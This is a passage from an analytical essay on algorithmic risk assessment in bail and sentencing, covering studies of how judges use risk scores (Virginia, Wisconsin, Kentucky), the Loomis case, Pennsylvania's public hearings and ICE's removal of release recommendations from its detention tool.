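Judges also did not follow the scores for young offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, after adjusting for which judge decided the case.

In a simulation where every offender below the cutoff avoided jail and prison, the share of eligible offenders locked up was about 19 percentage points lower. But the rate for offenders under 23 rose by about 12 points relative to the rate for older offenders (8 to 16 in other simulations), compared with an actual relative increase of about 4 points. Because about a quarter of eligible offenders were under 23, these results imply that fewer young offenders would have been locked up too, but that the drop would have been much larger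 for older offenders.

Judges who spare the young may be misjudging risk or pursuing another aim, and Stevenson and Doleac favor the second explanation. In the published article, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also argue that earlier studies, such as the one by Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, may have overestimated how many mistakes judges make, because those studies may also have left out the value judges place on leniency toward the young.

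Their explanation fits the details. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older offenders to avoid jail and prison, whether or not the tool recommended them for an alternative. Judges treated younger offenders more leniently even with the scores available, and they have a legal reason to do so.

But a judge who underestimates how often young people reoffend would give the same sentences. A score corrects that mistake only if the judge believes it, and some judges didn't. One told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The 4-point increase might mean that the scores corrected some judges' estimates of risk, or that those judges began to give youth less weight as a reason for mercy.

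*Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about the Virginia tool, found that the tool's influence depended partly on whether the community had alternative programs, such as treatment. A lack of programs explains why judges didn't follow many of the tool's recommendations, but it doesn't explain why the same judge would treat younger and older offenders differently, unless the available programs favored the young.

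A consistent sentencing pattern may also reflect an aim that courts are not allowed to pursue. In the same comparison, for example, Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than other offenders with the same scores and guideline sentences.

Judges may also have been protecting themselves from blame. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by roughly 24% after its introduction. The tool gave no estimate of how likely anyone was to reoffend, so judges probably didn't learn from it that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges a way to defend their decision if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime.

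Leniency toward the young has much better support in law than either of these, but it isn't universal. Stevenson and Slobogin cite an analysis of about 60 studies in which 57% found that older offenders got shorter sentences and 40% found longer ones. In Virginia, a deliberate aim seems the best explanation for most of the leniency, though the data can't rule out misjudged risk.

Even if all of it was deliberate, these data can't show whether the tool made sentencing better or worse. The study measures time behind bars and reoffending because the state keeps records of them, but those records don't show whether offenders got the sentences they deserved.

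### Grading an algorithm without an answer key

The same gap affects algorithms that recommend the sentence itself. Ryberg (2024) writes in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* that Malaysian courts already use such systems in some serious cases. Ryberg assumes for the sake of argument that developers have solved the usual problems of bias, secrecy and cost, and asks how anyone could tell which of two algorithms performs better.

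The easiest way to test a sentencing algorithm is to compare its sentences with those judges would give, which researchers can do at least roughly because past sentences are on record. But if a biased judge would give eight months where an unbiased one would give six, an algorithm that recommends eight gets a perfect score. Ryberg contrasts this with medicine, where developers want software that reads scans better than radiologists do. A later operation can show that a radiologist missed a tumor, but nothing that happens after sentencing shows what the right sentence was.

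The best argument for copying past sentences is consistency, since it seems unfair to punish this year's burglars more or less harshly than last year's. Ryberg replies that consistency is no reason to keep imposing past sentences if they were too harsh.

Ryberg thinks it would be better in principle to compare an algorithm's sentences with those that the best ethical theory of punishment requires. But philosophers don't agree on the best theory, and the leading ones don't specify exact sentences. Utilitarians usually lack the evidence to choose between six months and seven. Retributivists mostly explain how punishments should compare with each other, so they can say that robbery deserves more punishment than theft without saying how much either deserves. For the same reasons, it is hard to justify 12 and 24 months as the ends of a range.

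There is more agreement that current sentences are too long. Ryberg cites retributivists as well as people who care mainly about preventing crime, including Andreas von Hirsch, who argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. That suggests preferring whichever algorithm is more lenient. Taken literally, this test would favor an algorithm that never punished anyone. It also often fails to pick a winner, as one of Ryberg's examples shows:

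| Offender | Algorithm α | Algorithm β |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 4 months |
| B | 6 months | 3 months |
| C | 8 months | 9 months |

Suppose all six sentences are too harsh. Algorithm α is more lenient to two of the three offenders, but β imposes fewer months in total, 16 compared with 17. Ryberg knows of no modern retributivist who has explained how to compare patterns like these.

Ryberg concludes that nobody can yet say which of two similar sentencing algorithms performs better, but he accepts that a system recommending life in prison for every theft would be easy to reject. If a legislature had chosen a range of 12 to 24 months, it could also count how often an algorithm went outside it. That would test whether the algorithm followed the legislature's choice, though the choice itself could still be wrong.

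Developers face a related dilemma over training data. Courts might accept an algorithm trained on real sentences, but it may be no better than the judges. Training it on sentences that philosophers consider right could make it better in principle, but its recommendations would differ so much from current practice that Ryberg doubts governments would adopt it.

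## How a measured aim pushes out the others

Judges in Virginia continued to treat young offenders leniently after the state introduced a risk score that counted youth only as a risk factor. Many critics of risk assessment tools fear the opposite, that a judge who sees a number only for risk will come to decide mostly by risk.

Displacement happens when measuring and reporting one aim leads people to give less weight to unstated aims. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to jail a woman accused of stealing tools. The judge counts the usual harm of jailing someone as 0.2 of a crime and adds another 0.2 because the woman has a six-year-old, so the judge will jail her only if her risk of committing a crime is above 40%. Without a tool, the judge guesses 35% and releases her. A tool then gives a more accurate figure of 30%, which strengthens the case for release. But if the printed score draws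 the judge's attention away from the child, so that the child adds only 0.05, the threshold falls to 25% and the judge jails her. This decision is worse by the judge's own standards, even though the prediction is more accurate.

An inaccurate tool misstates a defendant's risk, and a biased tool makes larger or more frequent mistakes about one group than another. Developers can look for both faults by comparing scores with what defendants later did. That comparison can't reveal whether the measured aim has pushed out the others, because this can happen even when the scores are accurate and unbiased.

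Pushing out other considerations can sometimes serve justice. If a judge had been quietly giving weight to a defendant's race, a score that pushed race out of the decision would do some good.

### How an aim loses weight

Some aims lose out because nobody records whether they are met. A county can count missed hearings and new arrests, but no clerk records that someone lost a job or that a child was frightened. When officials review a tool after a year, they can see whether arrests fell but not whether more children spent a month without a parent. The missing records affect which tools and policies look successful, even if no judge behaves differently.

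A score can also draw more of a judge's attention to risk, because the 30% is written on the page while the judge has to remember the child without a reminder.

Following a recommendation gives a judge cover against blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who face an extra personal penalty if they depart from a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. In a simple version for bail, a crime has a harm of 1, a detention has a harm of *c*, and *b* is the blame the judge expects if a released defendant commits a crime. If *p* is the probability of that crime, the judge detains when *p* × (1 + *b*) is greater than *c*, so the threshold is *c* / (1 + *b*). The table uses invented amounts of blame and sets *c* at 0.4, the full harm of jailing the woman.

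| Situation | Blame for a crime after release | Threshold | Woman with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.5 | 27% | Jailed |
| Tool recommends release | 0.1 | 36% | Released |
| Tool recommends detention | 1 | 20% | Jailed |

The judge's opinion of the defendant's risk and of the harm of jail is the same in every row. When the tool recommends release, the judge's own reputation counts for less, and it had no proper place in the decision. A judge can also use a score to justify a decision already made. The defendant then gets the same result, but she can't respond to the real reason because she never hears it.

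Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. Suppose a county reports the share of released defendants who have no new arrest. If it released all 1,000 defendants in the earlier example, the figure would be 79%. If it released only the 600 with a 10% risk, the figure would be 90%. Officials could add those 11 points by jailing the other 400 defendants, 250 of whom would not have been arrested again. The PSA's measure of missed court dates depends on warrants, so judges could improve it by issuing fewer warrants, even if just as many defendants failed to appear. A measured aim can displace others in this way even in a court where judges never look at a risk score.

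### An experiment on the weight people give to risk

A change in judges' decisions after they see a risk score doesn't prove that the measured aim has pushed out the others, because they may have learned something about the defendant's risk from the score. In an earlier experiment, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to lock up a poor defendant and less likely to lock up a better-off one. The results couldn't show whether the judges had revised their estimates of risk or changed how much risk mattered to them.

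Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants did not have to be judges or lawyers. About half worked on bail decisions and the rest on decisions about government loans for home improvements.

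For the bail cases, Green and Chen trained a model on 47,141 felony defendants to predict whether someone would miss court or be arrested again. It was about as accurate as the tools courts use. It showed each defendant's risk in steps of 10% and made no recommendation.

Half of the participants saw the model's score, and half did not. Within each half, three-quarters decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants, and the rest only estimated the risk of 40 defendants from the same pool of 300. Green and Chen separated these tasks because asking people to estimate risk would make them think about risk, whether or not they had seen a score. To estimate how risky a defendant seemed to the people making decisions, they averaged the estimates of those making predictions, separately for people with and without the score.

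They then fitted a curve relating this perceived risk to detention. The curve uses odds, the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. With *r* as the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the results were:

without the score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with the score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds that people would choose detention by 1.82 if they had not seen the score and by 2.39 if they had. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, seeing the score reduced the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%. At 60%, it raised the chance from about 70% to 79%. At about 42%, the chance was the same with or without the score.

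People who saw the score detained a smaller share of defendants than people who didn't (42.1% compared with 44.5%) and had a lower false positive rate (24.4% compared with 26.9%). But the gap between their detention rates for Black and white defendants was wider, at 10.4 percentage points instead of 8.8. Participants considered Black defendants riskier on average, so responding more strongly to risk affected the two groups of defendants differently.

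Green and Chen also simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, and found that detention and false positives would have stayed about the same. The fall in both came from the change in how people weighted risk, which also added 1.9 points to the racial gap. This result is awkward for both critics and supporters of the tools. The shift that critics object to also produced the improvement. For supporters, the problem is that the false positive rate depends only on missed hearings and new arrests, so people who care more about risk will tend to score better on it, while whatever they care less about is not measured.

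In the loan setting, the score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants rejected about as many applications as before. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Green and Chen don't know why the score made people more cautious about loans at nearly every level of risk, but more sensitive to differences in risk in the other setting.

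The results are less certain because different participants made the predictions and the decisions. Those who made predictions could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, while those who made decisions could not, so the predictors had more reason to follow the score. If the decision-makers followed it less, they still saw the loan applicants as fairly risky, and some of their apparent caution is an artifact of this difference. This matters less for bail, where the average perceived risk hardly changed, but the bail result has another weakness. People's guesses about a defendant's risk probably vary a lot without a score and cluster around the score when they see one. Decisions would then follow the average guess more closely, and the curve would look steeper, even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out greater confidence as the explanation, which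 is related to this one but not quite the same.

Participants didn't seem to notice any change in how they weighed risk. Those who had seen the bail score based their decisions more on risk than those who hadn't, but expressed less support for doing so. Asking judges whether a score has changed their priorities may therefore reveal very little.

The defendants' profiles gave their age, race, gender, charge and record, but nothing about children or jobs. The experiment could therefore test whether risk gained weight against liberty in general, but not whether a score makes someone forget a particular defendant's child.

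### Scores in real hearings

Judges know the law, hear lawyers argue and may read about their mistakes in the newspaper. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large urban courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts.

Many of these judges used the scores they agreed with. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had carried a high-capacity magazine. Another judge, Hall, admitted to sometimes citing a score to justify a release that the victim opposed. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated tool guided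 the judge's decisions. When judges went against the tool, they said they were ruling "despite the" score and briefly gave a reason.

Although these judges fitted the score to their own views, it can still displace other facts when a judge is short of time. A judge called Brown described looking straight at the number when there was no time to read the file. Court staff and lawyers most often said a hearing lasted five minutes. A judge in a hurry may never reach the page that mentions a job or a child, so a score that would be one fact among many on a quiet morning can be nearly the only one considered on a busy day.

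The judges also said they feared news stories about someone they had released, but no comparable process seemed to hold them to account when they jailed a low-risk person. Esthappan's evidence is better on these pressures than on salience, because people may not notice when a number changes what they pay attention to.

A change in Kentucky's law gives stronger evidence about cover. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Judges already received a prediction that rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, so a judge who had been reading the predictions learned nothing new about any defendant from the recommendation.

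Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for these defendants. Some of that rise may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the predictions. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could recognize as low risk without a tool.

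Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame if a release goes badly. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if judges took the recommendation as the legislature's view of how much liberty should count and deferred to it. Either way, judges gave liberty more weight, though perhaps not equally for all defendants. In earlier slides on the project, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk.

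### The Wisconsin trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized trial of the PSA in real hearings, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no money up front. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout.

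The early analysis by Imai and colleagues covered 1,891 people and found almost no overall effect. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and to 705 of the 948 in the group with it. With the PSA, judges may have been more lenient toward women and more severe toward men with high scores.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each judge's decision in a slightly updated version of these data with the PSA's recommendation, which they calculated for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

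| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge gave signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who didn't. Those who saw it were harsher with some people and more lenient with others, and these differences nearly canceled out. The total can therefore stay about the same even when different people have to pay.

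Showing judges the PSA did not measurably reduce their errors, where an error means requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble or giving a signature bond to someone who did. If needless cash bail counts as heavily as a missed violent arrest, following the PSA in every case would have been worse than letting the judges decide without it, because it would have imposed cash bail more often, much of it needlessly.

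*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reports the final results, in which decisions moved modestly but clearly toward the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

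Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the PSA had no effect on crime in Dane County. It distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants there, and bail seems to have changed the behavior of only about 5% of them. The lack of an effect therefore doesn't show that judges ignored the tool. More of the people with a score of 5 had to find money for bail, and the trial showed no fall in arrests or missed hearings to offset that burden.

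Nobody asked the judges how risky they thought each defendant was, so the trial can't show whether the score informed them, drew their attention to risk or protected them from blame. The trial could also miss a lasting change, because the same judges handled cases with and without the printout. If months of reading scores had taught them to care more about risk, they would have done so in the odd-numbered cases too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

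Poor predictions may also have kept the effect small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates the PSA trial with more and less accurate recommendations, assuming that judges respond less to advice they find unreliable. In those simulations, low accuracy shrinks the measured effect on decisions. If real judges behave that way, a more accurate tool would influence them more, and the aims it omits would count for less.

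### Judges who override the tool

Judges who override a tool may be protecting those aims, or they may be making mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They measured how often the defendants each judge released missed court dates or were arrested again, and compared this with the rate the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges weren't penalized for being more lenient or stricter than the tool. As in the New York study, the researchers used differences between strict and lenient judges to help estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

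By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the tool. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money than the less successful judges, and much less to demographic factors such as race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges in the study at 62, so that 10% is only about six people.

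This comparison measures only misconduct, so it leaves out any other aim a judge pursued. A judge who accepted a greater risk of misconduct to spare a single parent from detention would look worse than the tool. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in their city lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of risk. They also found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. These checks don't cover family life, and a legal limit on what judges may consider doesn't show what they were trying to do.

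But some overrides are hard to defend as mercy. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, the less successful judges became more likely to jail other people with low scores. That looks like fear, and a tool that removed it would improve decisions. The data can't show what share of the remaining overrides served a legitimate aim.

Angelova and colleagues ask how to constrain the least skilled judges. If a court identified them by misconduct rates alone, it would also constrain any judge who accepted a little more risk to keep families together. Goodhart's law would then apply to the judges themselves, because those who wanted to keep their discretion would have a reason to stop accepting that risk.

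### Small effects, or effects in the wrong place to see

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. On this reading, the measured aim displaces little because judges mostly ignore the tools. Utah's judges rejected most recommendations to release, and Virginia's judges relied on their tool less over time. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were locked up, although judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the scores.

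The review somewhat understates the Wisconsin result. It treats the trial as showing no effect, but it relies on interim data and focuses on error rates. It also says that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, 70% is how often judges who never saw the PSA agreed with it. The final report's 13-point difference for one group is modest across the county but not trivial for the people in that group.

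A risk score might also displace few other factors because judges may already have been ignoring things like defendants' jobs and children. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe older research in which judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a British experiment, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

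The rival reading is that a measured aim displaces the others through policy and caseload, where studies of individual cases can't detect it. A legislature may write a rule around the score, and a county may use it to decide who gets a full hearing or a supervision officer. In the Wisconsin trial, cases with and without the printout came before the same court, with the same staff and rules. The trial measured the effect of the printout and would have missed any change that affected the whole county at once.

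Evidence from Kentucky supports part of this reading, because a new rule there changed many bail decisions while the predictions stayed the same. The changes were uneven. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a finding that rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than others before the rule, and that the gap then closed and reversed, partly because rural areas responded more. Albright's large effect on money bail is compatible with the small effect on jailing, because a decision about money doesn't determine who is released. The effects may not have lasted. Esthappan cites research in which Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then fell as administrators lost interest.

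Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 along with other policy changes. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county released more defendants, and missed court dates and new charges did not rise. Because the changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much the PSA contributed. But in Mecklenburg, as in Kentucky, policy built around predicted risk coincided with more leniency.

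The evidence suggests that a printed score, which judges are free to ignore, has so far done little to displace other aims, and that policy can change decisions more than a score does. No study described here has shown policy reducing the weight given to a legitimate aim, and in the better-documented cases policy moved decisions toward liberty. This is weak reassurance, because the studies measured release, arrests and missed hearings, so their results would not have shown a loss to any other aim.

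A better test would assign the tool to whole courts at random, so that rules and habits could change along with it. Researchers would ask some judges to estimate risk themselves, as Green and Chen did with their participants, and would follow defendants to find out who lost a job or custody of a child. This test would be slow and expensive, and judges might refuse to take part.

Dane County is planning changes to its criminal justice process, from first contact with the police to the end of a case. WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project* reports that the plan will have "clear goals and performance metrics". If those metrics cover only arrests and missed hearings, a policy that jails more single parents could look like an improvement.

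## Who sets the objective, and how it can be challenged

Somebody will have to choose Dane County's performance metrics, and residents who dislike the choice can't argue with it until they know what it was. The same goes for the objective of a risk assessment tool. Suppose a court jails the woman accused of stealing tools because her risk of a new arrest is 30%. To dispute the rule behind that decision, and not only the 30%, her lawyer would need to know five things:

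- The outcome variable: does a new arrest include one for shoplifting, or one for a charge that the prosecutor later drops?
- The cost ratio: how bad did officials think a needless detention was, compared with a crime?
- The threshold: at what risk does the rule recommend jail?
- The options: could the rule have recommended a text reminder or a ride to court?
- The constraints: does anything, such as a rule protecting a child's only carer, limit what the court may do however high the score?

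Different bodies usually make these choices, and it can happen that nobody has chosen the rule as a whole.

### Who would have chosen what in California

In August 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) to replace money bail with risk assessment. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020, so it never took effect. It is still a good example because its text and the draft court rules set out in detail who would decide what. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) traces those choices one by one.

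The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, would have kept a list of approved tools. The superior court in each of the 58 counties would have picked one and set up an office to score people after arrest. That office would have released most low-risk people and held high-risk people until a judge saw them. Each county court would have written its own rules for people in between. The table compares this with a locality that uses the PSA.

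| Choice | California under SB 10 | A locality using the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variable | Legislature named missed court and new crime; the tool's developer chose the recorded events | The foundation that built the tool |
| Cost ratio | Nobody stated it | Nobody has to state it |
| Threshold | A panel appointed by the Judicial Council | Local officials, in the decision-making framework |
| Options | Legislature for low and high risk, county courts for medium | State law, then local officials |
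| Constraints | Legislature excluded some charges from early release; county courts had to consider unfair classification | State law and the developer's conditions of use |

California's draft rules would have required county courts to release as many people as possible while reasonably assuring public safety and appearance in court. Someone who would jail half of all defendants and someone who would jail 2% could both accept that standard. The panel's cutoffs and the counties' rules for medium-risk defendants would have determined how much weight liberty received.

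An earlier version of the bill would have had a state agency select a single tool. Legislators dropped this after the county probation chiefs objected that it would limit local control. But counties might still have had little choice of tool. According to Faddoul and colleagues, the Judicial Council worried that only the PSA would meet the bill's validation requirements. In that case, a private foundation's choice of outcome variables would have applied statewide.

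Dividing the choices also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Solow-Niederman and colleagues imagine two ethnic groups whose average risk scores are 50% and 60%, with the same spread. If the state panel sets the cutoff for high risk at 70%, about 1% of the harmless people in the lower-scoring group get that label, compared with 10% in the other. Setting the cutoff at 65% for the lower-scoring group and 74% for the other would bring both figures to 4%. A county court had to consider whether its tool classified people unfairly, but it would probably have had no power to change the cutoffs.

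The state and the counties might not even have agreed on which group was worse off. In each of seven California counties, a larger share of white residents than of Asian residents have a four-year degree. In Monterey, for example, 42% of white residents and 36% of Asian residents do. When Solow-Niederman and colleagues combined the seven counties, the order reversed, to 44% of white residents and 47% of Asian residents, because most of the Asian residents live in San Mateo, where degrees are common. If a tool treated a degree as a sign of low risk, a state auditor would find that it slightly favored Asian defendants, while an auditor in any of the seven counties would find that it favored white defendants. The researchers recommend fewer layers of discretion, so that the public can tell who made each choice, but they don't say whether the state or the counties should be in charge.

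### What Eric Loomis could challenge

A defendant has less information with which to challenge the result when a company owns the formula. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated how the tool weighs facts about an offender as a trade secret. The dispute over that secrecy reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. It carried a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and so did the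 judge, who ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

He asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, to an individualized sentence, and to a sentence that did not depend on his being a man. The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, which included his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

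So Loomis could correct a mistake in his record, but he could hardly argue that those 12 arrests counted too heavily, because he couldn't find out how heavily they counted. Even the lawyers didn't know how COMPAS used gender. Loomis's side thought that being a man raised his score, while the state thought the software compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court never settled which was true. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court had declined without explanation.

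The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that its developers did not build it for sentencing.

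Justice Ann Walsh Bradley explained for the majority that COMPAS is a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because it predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, while a sentence also has other purposes, such as deterrence and retribution. The court could make this ruling about the objective without seeing the formula because it needed to know only what the tool predicts.

The restrictions are hard to enforce, though. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. Any judge can say this and may believe it, but in Green and Chen's experiment, people who had seen a risk score seemed unaware that they were giving risk more weight. The required warnings are also mostly about accuracy, and none of them covers what chance of reoffending a "high" score represents or who set the threshold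 for "high".

### Pennsylvania's hearings

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission published almost everything about its tool. The legislature ordered the commission in 2010 to adopt one, and the commission released five versions for public comment between 2015 and 2019. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) describes a hearing in Philadelphia where witness after witness opposed the fourth version.

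Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania objected that every man got one point for his sex and every woman got none. She could be specific because the commission had published the points, whereas Loomis's lawyer had to guess. The commission then found that removing the point would leave men's risk categories unchanged but raise the share of women labeled high risk from 7.9% to 14.0%, and it kept the point. People can still object to any use of sex in sentencing, but publishing the points let both sides argue about a known number.

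They also argued about accuracy. The Reverend Gregory Holston, who led an interfaith group, called the tool's high-risk predictions "a coin flip". The commission answered with these figures in the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019):

| | Labeled low risk | Labeled high risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 19,431 | 10,967 | 30,398 |
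| Reoffended | 3,507 | 11,947 | 15,454 |
| Everyone | 22,938 | 22,914 | 45,852 |

Holston's figure is for the people labeled high risk, 52% of whom reoffended. The commission started instead with the 15,454 people who reoffended, 77% of whom had been labeled high risk, and said that this disproved the coin-flip "myth". Both percentages are correct. The 52% matters more to people who fear needlessly harsh sentences, and the 77% to people who fear missing a dangerous offender. Assigning the labels by coin flip would have been worse on both measures, since about 34% of the people labeled high risk would have reoffended, and half of the reoffenders would have had that label.

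But the 77% gives too good an impression. The table omits the proposal's third category, "typical" risk, which covered about 68% of offenders. The proposal would have labeled only about 16% of offenders high-risk, while about 33% reoffended, so even if every high-risk label had been correct, it would have missed more than half of the people who reoffended.

The 16% came from a statistical convention of putting the cutoffs one standard deviation above and below the average score. The commission defended this as a way to avoid the "political" process of choosing cutoffs by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. But any cutoff implies such a ratio, as the quota of jail beds did in the earlier example. The same method would also have labeled the same share of people high risk even if everyone had become half as likely to reoffend.

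The commission eventually had to make the judgment it had tried to avoid. It asked a team of Carnegie Mellon University students to review the tool, and they thought too many people labeled high risk did not reoffend. They recommended raising the high-risk cutoff from 10 points to 12 out of 18. The commission agreed, which reduced the high-risk group to just under 5% of offenders.

The state bar association voted unanimously against the tool, but suggested that if the aim was to give judges more information about some offenders, the judges did not need to see the scores. The commission also adopted this idea. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the sentencing form for both low-risk and high-risk offenders carries the note "Additional Information Recommended" and does not show which category the person is in. The Code's *Sentence Risk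 Assessment Instrument standards* require the judge to consider any additional information received and to record whether any was received. The tool took effect in July 2020.

This was probably the most important change to come out of the hearings, because a mistaken high-risk label now leads to an unnecessary report, where before it might have led to extra months in prison. That makes it much easier to defend a tool that is wrong about nearly half of the people it labels high risk. Judges who don't see a risk category are also less likely to let it displace their other aims. A defendant doesn't see the category on the form either, but a lawyer could work it out from the published points.

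Most of the opponents wanted no tool at all. The ACLU of Pennsylvania describes more than three years of hearings in which thousands of people spoke out against using risk assessment at sentencing. The commission could not agree to that because the legislature had ordered it to adopt a tool. LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019) shows that a bill to repeal the order died in committee.

### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

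US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the objective of its own tool without hearings. The Department of Homeland Security had adopted the tool in 2012 for people in ICE custody. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) says the department intended the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk of flight or danger.

According to the federal court opinion *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit said the tool could at first recommend release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. They said ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. The article *Risk Assessment as Policy* dates the second change to June 5, 2017, and confirms that only detention and referral to a supervisor remained.

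In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the department admitted removing "release" and said it did so to bring the process into line with President Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release".

Risk assessment tools are usually tested by comparing their scores with what people later did. That test could not have revealed that the option to recommend release had been removed, even for someone correctly predicted to appear at every hearing. The plaintiffs said that ICE had also altered the scoring so that it classified significantly more people as risks. The usual test might have caught that change, but only if outsiders had access to the method. Evans and Koulish were the first to obtain and publish it, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), eight years after the department adopted the tool.

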